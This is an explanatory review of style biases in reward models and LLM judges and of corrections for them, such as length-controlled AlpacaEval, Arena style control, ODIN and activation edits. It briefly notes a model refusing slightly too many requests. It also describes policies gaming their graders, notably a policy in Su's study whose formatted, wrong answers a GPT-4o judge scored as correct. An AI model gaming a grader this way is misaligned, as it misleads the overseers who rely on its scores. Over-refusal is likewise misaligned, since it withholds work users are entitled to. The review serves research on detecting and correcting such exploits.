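All five reward models favor wording typical of Qwen2.5-7B, including the two built on Llama, so they aren't simply favoring the wording of the language model each was built on. Skywork-Qwen-8B has a correlation of only +0.06 with the phrasing of Qwen3-8B, the model it is built on.

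Quality may explain part of the result. If good answers tend to use wording to which a capable model assigns high probability, even a reward model that measured only quality would show a positive correlation. Consistent with this, the scores of all five reward models correlated negatively with wording typical of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much weaker model. The analysis also pools answers to different prompts, whose scores aren't comparable. Fein and colleagues didn't rank language models with and without this effect, so we don't know whether it changes any model's rank.

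Few studies have ranked language models by reward and then checked the order. Zhang et al. and Huang et al. compared rankings before and after a correction, while Zhu et al. compared rewards with human ratings. All three studies used AlpacaEval's prompts. None tested the newer reward models that penalize padded solutions in mathematics, so it is unclear whether those reward models would unfairly favor terse language models.

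### Correcting the verdicts of an LLM judge

Corrections for style are much more common when the evaluator is an LLM judge. The best-known example comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval asks a version of GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both wrote answers of the same length. It starts by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

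P(model preferred) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

The model term measures how much better or worse the model is than the baseline overall. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The tanh function flattens at large values, so going from 100 extra words to 200 matters more than going from 1,100 to 1,200. The regression estimates φ, the effect of length, separately for each model. The corrected win rate comes from setting the length difference to zero and averaging the predictions.

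Suppose a model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length coefficient φ is 0.8, the model term is −0.3 and the instruction term is zero. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, and the predicted win rate is σ(0.31), or 58%. Removing the length term lowers the win rate to σ(−0.3), or 43%, which ranks the model below the baseline instead of above it.

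In the real data, the correction raised the win rate of one 2023 version of GPT-4 (gpt4_0613) from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. Its answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4% and gained five places. The models that fell furthest were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the hypothesis that such models had exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

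The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, but the difference isn't conclusive (p = 0.07). A stronger argument for the correction is that it makes the win rate harder to manipulate. The table shows win rates when the researchers asked each model to be concise, gave it no special instruction, or asked for as much detail as possible.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Normal: raw | Normal: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
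|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| gpt4_0613 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Without the correction, GPT-4 Turbo with concise answers ranks below Mixtral with detailed ones. GPT-4 Turbo stays well ahead of the other three models under all instructions once the correction is applied. Under normal instructions, the correction also reverses the order of Mixtral and gpt4_0613, from a 2.5-point lead for Mixtral to a 6.5-point lead for gpt4_0613.

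The correction works less well for some models. The gap between gpt4_0613's concise and detailed answers shrinks only from 13.8 points to 12.2. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since the detailed answers probably contain more useful material. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that the corrected win rate could still be manipulated by changing the requested length, which moved one Llama-3-8B model's result between 23% and 29%.

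Any such correction creates new ways to cheat. A developer could cut off the answers that a model does badly on, so that the regression attributes the losses to short length and raises the corrected win rate. Dubois and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before attributing them to length.

### Correcting human votes

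Chatbot Arena applies a similar method to votes by people. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which they call style control; it first appeared in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The site normally estimates each model's strength β with a Bradley–Terry model. Style control adds terms for differences in style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

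The four z terms describe differences in length and in the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The regression estimates their effects γ together with the models' strengths. For length, z is based on

(tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

so that a difference of 20 tokens counts for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) and very little between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).

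Unlike AlpacaEval's correction, this one applies the same style effects to all models. Length had by far the largest effect, and markdown mattered much less. In the August 2024 ranking, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

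GPT-4o-mini's high position had surprised many people because it was a small, cheap model. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its comparisons with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted GPT-4o-mini's distinctive use of lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests. The four style terms don't directly adjust for refusals, so refusing too often can still lower a model's rank after the correction.

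GPT-4o-mini's fall also matters for Zhu and colleagues' results, because they used that model as their reference. If its rating partly reflected its style, some of the mismatch they found may come from the voters' preferences rather than from errors in the reward models.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to the number of emojis and to sentiment, rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face lists ranks with and without style control. There, an early version of Grok 3 ties for first without style control and ranks third with it.

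Both leaderboard corrections have stayed in use longer than the models whose rankings they first changed. Chatbot Arena is now called Arena, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records new models in October 2026. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate still appears in 2026 research, including the studies by Fein and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues.

### Should a ranking ignore style?

One objection to these corrections is that they remove something users want. If people prefer clear headings and fuller explanations, a model that provides them is better for those people, and a ranking of preferences should reflect that. Similarly, AlpacaEval's designers originally left length uncorrected because they had found that people had comparable biases in the data they analyzed.

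They changed their minds after developers began to compete on the leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues argue that models could exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that probably wouldn't work on people. People may prefer a 300-word answer to a 150-word one without wanting every answer to be longer. A judge or reward model that learned only the general tendency could keep rewarding longer answers well after people stopped preferring them.

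Human votes are also an imperfect measure of what serves users. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. These evaluators sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A user who doesn't notice an error may prefer the answer that contains it. Style is also usually easier to change than knowledge, since a user can ask for a shorter answer or a list but can't make a model more accurate by asking.

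The objection is stronger when style and substance are correlated. If a reasoning question calls for an explanation, writing one can make the answer longer and more likely to be correct. A regression on votes can't fully separate these effects, so it may attribute some of the benefit of the reasoning to length and unfairly lower the model's rating. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose randomized trials to measure the effect of style. Arena makes a similar point about positive sentiment, which may be more common in better answers.

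Showing rankings with and without the style correction lets readers decide for themselves how much style should count. If model A leads in both, the measured style features probably don't explain its lead. If the order changes, as in the invented example, the choice between the models depends on whether the extra words are useful for the task. Reward-model rankings could also be shown both ways, since Huang and colleagues found that AlpacaEval's regression also worked on the rankings from their eight reward models.

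## How do they distort comparisons of fine-tuning methods?

Researchers usually compare fine-tuning methods by training a copy of the same language model with each one and comparing the copies' rewards or win rates. The copies are often close in quality, so a style bias in the grader can easily change their ranking. Training adds to this risk because a method may raise reward by teaching the model stylistic habits that the grader overrates.

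Suppose a reward model scores answers to factual questions as follows:

score = accuracy + 0.004 × words

| Invented policy | Accuracy | Average words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) | 60% | 120 | 1.08 |
| Method X | 62% | 150 | 1.22 |
| Method Y | 58% | 220 | 1.46 |

Method Y has the highest score and the lowest accuracy. Its answers are 70 words longer than X's, which adds 0.28 points to its score, while its lower accuracy subtracts only 0.04. Even a bonus of 0.0006 points per word would put Y ahead of X. A length penalty can also put the wrong method first. If each word lowered the score by 0.001 points, supervised fine-tuning would score 0.48 and X would score 0.47, despite X's real improvement over it.

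### How a worse method can win

A biased score can favor the wrong method by four routes, and one experiment can involve several of them.

A comparison may grade a policy with the same reward model that was used to train it. That policy has had thousands of training steps to learn what the reward model scores too highly, while a policy trained only by supervised fine-tuning has had none. The first policy's final reward shows how well it optimized the score, which can differ from how good its answers are.

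Methods also differ in how strongly they optimize for reward, so they exploit the same bias to different degrees. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, for example, iterative DPO led to far more bold type than offline DPO, although both used the same reward model. If that reward model had ranked the two methods, part of iterative DPO's lead would have come from bold type.

Fine-tuning can change the length of a model's answers even without a reward model, and DPO often does. Any grader whose scores depend on length will then score that change as a difference in quality.

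Researchers also use scores to choose among settings and saved checkpoints. Suppose an earlier checkpoint of method Y had 62% accuracy, 130-word answers and a score of 1.14. A researcher who picks the highest-scoring checkpoint would discard it and keep the later one, which has 58% accuracy and a score of 1.46. Method Y isn't necessarily bad, but the researcher would report its less accurate version because the score is biased.

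### What a "gold" reward model can show

Human judgements are expensive, so many studies use a second, stronger reward model to compare methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the best-known design, in which a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and measured the result with the gold model.

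The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gold scores followed two different curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

PPO: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly further optimization reduces it. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

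Best-of-n changes the policy's output very little for the improvement it brings. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. PPO has to drift much further, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Comparing the two methods at a single KL can therefore mislead. With invented constants a = 1.5 and b = 0.3 for best-of-n, and a = 1 and b = 0.3 for PPO, best-of-n leads by 1.2 to 1.0 at a KL of 1, but PPO leads by 2.0 to 1.8 at a KL of 9. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much different algorithms have optimized. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak.

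Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given drift but did not measurably improve the gold score. Researchers who graded with the training reward model would have concluded that the penalty helped the policy improve more for the same drift. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Some of the gap between the two scores would appear even if the proxy had no systematic bias. If a proxy's score is the gold score plus independent random error, and both follow normal distributions, then for answers selected by their proxy score

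expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

If the proxy's error has the same variance as true quality, half of any rise in the proxy score is real. Such error exaggerates gains but wouldn't make the gold score fall as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute that fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, such as much longer ones.

An experiment with a gold model can show how far a method can optimize an imperfect proxy before its outputs score worse on the gold model, but not whether people would prefer the winning method's outputs. A proxy trained on the gold model's labels tends to inherit its style biases. If the gold model overrates long answers, a method that produces them scores higher on both models, and the experiment counts this as a genuine improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up misses any mismatch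 between the labels and what people want, and that reward models may be correlated with one another.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that how far a model can drift before the gold reward starts to fall must also depend on how many comparisons were used to train the proxy. Two methods whose reward models were trained on different amounts of data may therefore do best at different amounts of drift, and a single shared limit on drift could favor one of them.

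### The same pattern without a proxy

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, which train on the same kind of preference pairs but use different loss functions. They used each method to train models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, with seven values of the drift penalty β. DPO has no separate reward model, so the gold standard was GPT-4's verdicts on how the models' summaries compared with those in the dataset.

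For all three methods, win rates rose as the policy moved away from its starting point, then fell. Runs that allowed the policy to move far often peaked after a quarter of the training data. A study that compared methods only after one full pass through the data would partly rank them by how much they had declined since their peak.

Using the same β for every method doesn't solve this. At the same β, IPO drifted less than DPO and SLiC and seemed less prone to decline, so a comparison at one shared β would compare policies that had drifted by different amounts. Model size also mattered. The largest model (6.9 billion parameters) showed little or no decline under IPO, while the 1-billion-parameter model declined almost at once under all three methods. A ranking from small models might therefore not hold for larger ones.

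Accuracy on held-out preference pairs did not help choose among the runs. For DPO and SLiC it had little or no correlation with the win rate, and for IPO the correlation disappeared among runs of the same model size.

### A reward for word count, on several tests

*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024) started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had been supervised fine-tuned on HH, then trained it using PPO with a reward equal to the number of words in the response divided by 100. The resulting policy is a useful test of graders because it had no incentive to be correct or relevant.

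GPT-4, acting as the judge, scored the length-trained policy higher than the supervised one on Vicuna-Bench (67.5 vs. 50.0) and AlpacaEval (16.9 vs. 15.9), but lower on MT-Bench (3.4 vs. 3.9). The length-trained policy also beat two policies trained against learned reward models on Vicuna-Bench, including one that used OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model (61.3), but trailed both on AlpacaEval. Its answers averaged 351 tokens, up from 126, and contained much more repetition.

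Kim and Seo also scored the policy with Starling-RM-34B, a stronger reward model that served as the gold standard. The Starling score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell sharply, although the length reward kept increasing. Singhal and colleagues, whose length formula did as well as a learned reward model, had trained for at most 400 steps. Both results may be right, since the length reward would rank very differently at step 400 than at step 5,000.

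In a second set of runs, Kim and Seo trained on AlpacaFarm data and added SuperNI, a collection of language tasks with reference answers. The last hand-written reward in the table uses length, repetition and relevance for open questions, and similarity to a reference answer for closed ones.

| Reward used in PPO | AlpacaEval win rate | Relevant sentences | SuperNI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 23.2% | 88.2% | 34.9 |
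| Length | 24.1% | 64.5% | 7.4 |
| Length without repetition | 41.6% | 81.3% | 13.1 |
| Length without repetition, plus relevance | 41.5% | 84.8% | 22.6 |
| Separate rewards for open and closed questions | 37.2% | 86.4% | 34.9 |
| UltraRM-13B | 34.1% | 85.1% | 28.8 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 44.0% | 87.3% | 17.3 |

The policy trained with Starling-RM-34B has the highest AlpacaEval win rate, but its SuperNI score is half that of the supervised policy. The policy trained with the reward for non-repetitive length is second by win rate and second to last on SuperNI. Researchers who reported only AlpacaEval would recommend rewards that badly damaged performance on other tasks.

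The SuperNI scores are also biased by length, but against long answers. They use ROUGE-L, which compares an answer's wording with that of the reference and usually falls when the answer contains extra words. A policy that gives the right answer and then adds more text would lose points, which may explain some of the fall from 34.9 to 7.4. The drop in relevant sentences from 88.2% to 64.5% is better evidence that the length-trained policy's answers had become worse, although GPT-4 made those judgements too.

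### A judge that trained the policy and graded it

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-4o graded answers in both training and testing. GPT-4o served as an LLM judge, so this isn't direct evidence about learned reward models. Su compared four mixtures of rewards on four language models, using GRPO for all 16 runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on questions from HotpotQA. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference, and the reward was 1 for "correct" and 0 for anything else.

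Around step 400, this policy's measured accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had never trained on, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs. Su then checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. The table gives results for 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training.

| Policy | Judge says correct | Contains the reference answer |
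|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base model | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA reward only | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA reward only | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The judge rated training on HotpotQA alone as by far the best recipe for Qwen3-4B, but it ranked last of the three Qwen3-4B rows in the check against reference answers. The three rows differed by only a few answers out of 150 in that check.

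According to Su's table, 6.7% of all answers contained the reference, not 6.7% of the "correct" answers, as Su writes in the summary. Of the 47 answers that the judge accepted, about 7 (15%) contained it. The accuracy of 95% comes from the training curve. The later snapshot shows 31.3%, and Su doesn't explain the difference. Either way, most of the apparent gain was false.

Repeating the measurement wouldn't have exposed the problem. When GPT-4o graded the same SimpleQA answers five times, it made the same mistakes each time, and the results stayed between 32% and 34%.

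The policy's answers had become longer, with headings, bullet points and sections labeled "Key context". To test the effect of this style, Su had GPT-4o add structure to answers without changing their content, then grade them again. Accuracy on SimpleQA rose by 10 to 12 points for all four Qwen3-4B policies. Su argues that the exploiting policy gained little because its style was already optimal for the judge. This explanation fits the results with a different rewriter, which lowered that policy's accuracy by 1.3 points, but not the results with GPT-4o, which raised it by 10.0 points.

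GPT-4o may also have corrected some answers while rewriting them, since it has factual knowledge that a 4-billion-parameter model lacks. Su gives no reference-match figures for the rewritten answers. The reformatting test is therefore weaker evidence than the missing references.

Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one that checks only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and saw no further exploitation. But the new judge scores answers in both training and evaluation, so the evaluation might not reveal a weakness that a policy learned to exploit during training.

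### Comparing methods by score and length together

Comparing methods at one average length each doesn't show how they would compare at other lengths. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) therefore run each method many times with different settings and plot every policy's score against its average answer length. For each method, they keep a policy only if no other run scored higher with answers of the same average length or shorter. These policies form a curve called a Pareto front, and the better method is the one whose curve is higher at the same length.

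In the invented example, a researcher would retrain method Y with settings that yield 150-word answers, the same length as X's. If Y then reached an accuracy of 59%, it would score 1.19 against X's 1.22, and ranking the methods by reward model score would give the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

Chen and colleagues used Vicuna-7B, a chat model, as the starting policy and trained reward models on human comparisons from OpenAssistant. GPT-4 judged each policy against the starting model on 300 prompts:

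win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / prompts

They varied several settings that might make a policy exploit length less. The third row of the table shows training on answers from a slightly older version of the policy, which might be less likely to contain exploits.

| Setting | What the curves showed |
|---|---|
| Larger KL penalty | Shorter answers, but lower scores, as the policy stayed closer to its starting point |
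| Tighter limit on each PPO update | About 2.5 points higher |
| More answers from an older policy | Longer answers, and lower scores near the starting model's length |
| Cap on the reward | Higher scores with a suitable cap, but too low a cap hindered learning |
| Penalty on length | Higher curve |

A larger KL penalty shortened answers, but the scores show that the policy also learned less, which a comparison of length alone would miss. Once the reward was capped, the size of the penalty made little difference near the starting model's length. The curves also did not show that reusing older answers helped, though it had seemed a promising safeguard. *ODIN* concludes that no simple rule for tuning these settings reliably gives a better curve.

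Some of the differences are small. On 300 prompts, a difference of 2.5 points in win score is about eight net wins. A Pareto front also keeps only the best runs, so a method with more runs has more chances of a lucky result. Chen and colleagues allowed for this when they tested their own reward model, which they designed to ignore length. They ran a larger search for the ordinary reward model, including reward caps and length penalties, and their own model still had a higher curve above 210 tokens.

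Eight students also compared policies whose responses were matched in length, and they preferred the policy trained with the new reward model in every comparison, most clearly at 260 tokens. On four benchmarks with known answers, the two kinds of policy scored within one point of each other, and at 260 tokens the ordinary policy scored slightly higher on two of them. The new reward model may have improved how the policy answers open questions, but there is little sign that it made the policy more knowledgeable or better at reasoning.

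### When DPO looks better because it writes more

DPO can lengthen answers by far more than the length gap in its training data. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH dialogues and on Reddit summaries. Chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 80 tokens against 76 for dialogue and 38 against 35 for summaries. The DPO policy's answers were about twice as long on average.

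A test on the preference data would have missed DPO's reliance on length. DPO's implicit reward, the score that its formula assigns to an answer, had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers that the trained policy wrote. Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller models relied on length even more in this setting.

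To compare policies at similar lengths, Park and colleagues added a length term to DPO. The probability that the model assigns to the labeled preference becomes

σ(implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected + α × (tokens in chosen − tokens in rejected))

When α is 0.01, the added term gives a chosen answer 0.5 points if it is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one. Training then has to change the policy less for that pair, and more for a pair whose chosen answer is shorter.

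The length term made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rates, which rose slightly on dialogues and fell slightly on summaries. Because GPT-4, the judge, tends to favor longer answers, Park and colleagues also compared runs whose answers were equally long. Standard DPO can keep answers short with a large β, which holds the policy close to its starting point. At the same answer length, runs with a small β and the length term had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogues and close to 15% higher on summaries, so letting the policy drift further had improved the answers.

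The length-corrected runs also drifted further from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, than the runs they matched in length. Length and KL divergence were only weakly related, so runs matched in length can still differ in drift. When Rafailov and colleagues compared runs at equal drift, the same correction did worse than standard DPO if the policy stayed close to the starting model, and it didn't prevent the later decline in win rates.

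Length can also mislead researchers about when to stop training. DPO had a reputation for reaching its best results on HH within a few hundred steps. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, standard DPO had its highest win rate within the first tenth of the first pass over the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. The length-corrected run improved steadily for two passes and finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long, and less than 40% of the drift from the starting model. Park and colleagues suspect that standard DPO quickly exploits the judge's preference for length and then fails to learn subtler features. The evidence is only one pair of runs and 256 prompts, with a margin of error of several points, but it shows how relying on win rate could lead a researcher to stop training too early.

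### Newer comparisons that report length

More recent papers often report length alongside win rate, and several find that length complicates their results. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) compares algorithms trained with the same reward model, ArmoRM. DPO and SimPO learned from which answer scored higher, while QRPO and REBEL learned from the scores themselves. Only DPO and SimPO showed a clear length bias. Converting scores into preferences discards how much higher one answer scored than the other, which may reintroduce a bias that ArmoRM's developers had tried to remove from its scores.

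SimPO's answers were also shorter on average than DPO's, yet its implicit reward correlated just as strongly with length. So matching average length would not have shown that SimPO was free of the bias.

A grader's length correction can also change how methods rank. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared two ways of choosing the preferred answer in each DPO training pair, using GPT-4o's judgment or always picking the larger model's answer. The model trained on GPT-4o's choices scored unexpectedly low on AlpacaEval 2, and its answers were about 200 characters longer than the other model's. The paper suggests that the benchmark's length correction caused the low score. This is plausible, but calculating the uncorrected win rates would be a better test.

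*BA-DPO* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its comparison of several corrections to DPO on MultiPref, a collection of human preferences. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the judge gave higher scores to methods with longer answers, from 4.9 for the starting model to 6.7 for the method with the longest answers. Standard DPO scored 6.5 and the proposed method 6.1, but the paper says it can't separate this difference from the proposed method's shorter answers. The length term from Park and colleagues, which the paper also tests, removed 77% to 89% of the length that DPO had added, but the policy then preferred the shorter answer in pairs that differed in length.

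A win is easier to interpret when the winning method also produces shorter answers, because a judge's preference for length can't explain it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that using its corrected reward model in PPO led to a higher win rate with less verbose answers. The judge could still favor some other feature of the shorter answers, such as their formatting.

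### What makes a comparison credible?

An independent grader should have had no part in training the policies or choosing their checkpoints. Using a different reward model isn't enough, because reward models often share training data, and many learned from GPT-4's preferences. Researchers can test a grader's independence by giving it pairs of responses with the same content in different styles. If it favors the same style as the training reward model, their agreement is weak evidence of quality. Blind human comparisons also help, although people have style preferences too and miss factual errors.

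Tasks with known answers can reveal when a method's gains appear only in the grader's judgments. An exact check is better than ROUGE-L, which can penalize long answers, or a search for the reference answer anywhere in the text, which can reward a response for listing several candidates. These tasks don't measure the quality of advice or letters, so they can't replace a chat evaluation. They are most useful for finding methods that raise reward while lowering accuracy, as in the invented example.

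The best way to compare methods at matched length is to train each one at several lengths and compare the curves. Cutting off long answers afterwards would be unfair because it may remove their conclusions. All policies should also generate answers in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones. As the number of partial answers increased, both DPO and PPO policies produced extremely long answers, although the policies themselves hadn't changed. Matching length doesn't remove other differences, so researchers should also count headings, lists and bold type.

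Comparing methods at equal drift from the starting model is a good check when they are variants of one algorithm. Researchers have to measure the KL divergence each policy actually reached, because the same β can lead to different amounts of drift. For algorithms as different as PPO and best-of-n, equal KL doesn't mean equal optimization, and which method wins can depend on the KL limit chosen. Researchers can instead plot each method's independent score over a range of drift, choose its best point on one set of prompts, and compare the chosen policies on another set.

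## Can the biases be removed?

Researchers can reduce a chosen style bias in a reward model, often with little loss of accuracy on benchmarks. It is less clear that policies trained with the corrected reward model are better. A correction can remove useful information along with the bias, or cause some other unwanted change in the policy.

Corrections can change a reward model's training data, its design, its finished scores or its internal activations.

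### Adding counterfactual pairs to the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models further on counterfactual pairs, so that extra jargon, length or vagueness no longer predicted which answer was better.

The labels on these pairs determine how far the correction goes. Suppose a reward model adds b points for jargon. In a pair that differs only in jargon, everything else in the two scores cancels, so if the version with jargon is rejected, the loss is log(1 + e^b). This loss keeps falling as b drops below zero, so a developer who labeled every pair this way would eventually teach the model to penalize jargon. If the version with jargon is preferred in half of the pairs, the total loss is lowest at b = 0.

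The extra training reduced the reward models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% of the test pairs, a drop of about a sixth. The method needs a new set of rewritten pairs for each feature, and the reward model also learns from anything else the rewriter changed. For example, if the rewriter adds qualifications whenever it lengthens an answer, training against length also teaches the reward model to penalize qualifications.

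### A second head for length

ODIN, the reward model that Chen and colleagues designed to ignore length, has two output layers, or heads, that read the same internal activations. One head is for quality and the other for length. In training, the sum of their two scores has to predict the labeller's choice through the usual Bradley–Terry loss. A second term in the loss separates the heads:

|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

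Lowering this term moves the quality head's correlation with length toward 0 and the length head's correlation toward 1. A third term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, which makes it harder for them to use the same information. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only the quality score.

Suppose a long answer scores 2.0 for quality and 1.4 for length, while a short one scores 2.5 for quality and 0.3 for length. The long answer has the higher total, 3.4 to 2.8, but the short one wins 2.5 to 2.0 when the length head is removed.

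The training cannot separate padding from useful detail. If complete answers tend to be longer, some of the reward for completeness may end up in the length head, which the developer then discards. This could explain why Bu and colleagues found that ODIN made more than twice as many errors as a standard reward model on pairs where people favored the longer answer.

### Subtracting the expected effect of length

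Huang and colleagues correct the scores of a finished reward model without any training. They assume that a score is the sum of the answer's quality and a bias that depends only on its length. To estimate the bias, they score a large set of answers and use local regression. For each length, this method fits a line through the scores of answers with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight. The height of the line is the score to expect at that length, and the correction subtracts it:

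corrected score = r(x, y) − expected score for an answer of that length

One way to correct for length bias is to subtract the average score of answers of about the same length from each answer's score. If a 300-word answer scores 2.6 and similar-length answers average 2.2, its corrected score is 0.4. An 80-word answer that scores 1.9, where similar-length answers average 1.2, has a corrected score of 0.7 and now ranks above the longer one. The method estimates these averages by fitting each line only to answers of nearby lengths, so it can follow a curve that rises steeply for short answers and flattens for long ones.

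If longer answers in the set really are better, the correction subtracts some of their quality too.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal activations just before the output layer. For the length correction, they record the activations for verbose correct solutions and for concise ones, and average each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. They then remove that direction from the activations h of every new answer:

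h′ = h − α × (p · h) × p

Here p · h is the component of the activations h along the direction p, and α sets the strength of the edit. Setting α = 1 removes that component entirely.

In a reward model with a linear output layer, the score is w · h plus a constant, where w holds the layer's weights. The direction p therefore contributes (w · p) × (p · h) to the score. Suppose w · p is −0.3, and p · h is 2 for a concise solution and 5 for a verbose one. The contributions are −0.6 and −1.5, so verbosity lowers the verbose solution's score by 0.9 points relative to the concise one. The edit removes both contributions. It works equally well on a reward model biased toward verbosity, where w · p is positive.

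Setting α = 1 also guarantees that the two groups of solutions that defined p have exactly the same average score after the edit, so only results on other answers are evidence that the edit works.

The length edit made several reward models much better at recognizing padded correct solutions. It lowered the five reward models' mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Among the recent models, AllenAI-Llama-8B lost the most, falling from 79.8% to 77.9%. Fein and colleagues used a lenient statistical test that allowed losses of up to five points, but the actual losses were small.

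The edit for expressed uncertainty had larger effects. Its direction separates the unsure versions of the earlier test's answers from the direct versions. The table gives averages over the same four question collections.

| Reward model | Unsure correct beats direct wrong: before | After | Unsure wrong beats direct wrong: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 40% | 49% | 34% | 46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 28% | 60% | 5% | 60% |
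| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 53% | 74% | 13% | 64% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% | 75% | 26% | 70% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 46% | 72% | 5% | 60% |

After the edit, all four recent models prefer a wrong answer that admits doubt to one that doesn't. The edit also revealed that Skywork-Llama-8B favors directness mainly on questions it can judge, which the bias had hidden. Before the edit, it preferred the direct version of a correct answer 98% of the time on questions it could judge and 94% on questions it couldn't. Afterwards, the figures were 65% and 39%.

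The right strength for the edit varies between models. In the test with labels for low, medium and high confidence, the full edit raised the correlation between preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, presumably because that model's preference for high confidence already carried some information about correctness. At α = 1.5, the correlation was close to zero for all five models.

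Edits can also shrink the differences between scores without changing which answer wins. When Fein and colleagues removed the uncertainty direction from Skywork-Llama-8B, the average gap between chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 fell from 20.2 points to 5.2, but accuracy only went from 89.4% to 89.3%. Under the formula for the optimal policy, shrinking the gap this much is roughly equivalent to raising the drift penalty β fourfold. A developer who kept β the same would get a policy that had moved less from its starting point, and might attribute the effects of that smaller move to the removal of the bias.

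### Why the edit fails for agreement

The same method did not work for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues built a direction from answers that accept a user's suggestion and answers that reject it. Removing this direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B reduced its average acceptance of wrong suggestions only from 52% to 50%. But on questions the model got wrong by itself, its acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 82% to 28%. On school mathematics, the edit raised acceptance of wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%. Skywork-Qwen-8B's acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 26% to 18%, but its acceptance of correct ones also fell, from 44% to 26%.

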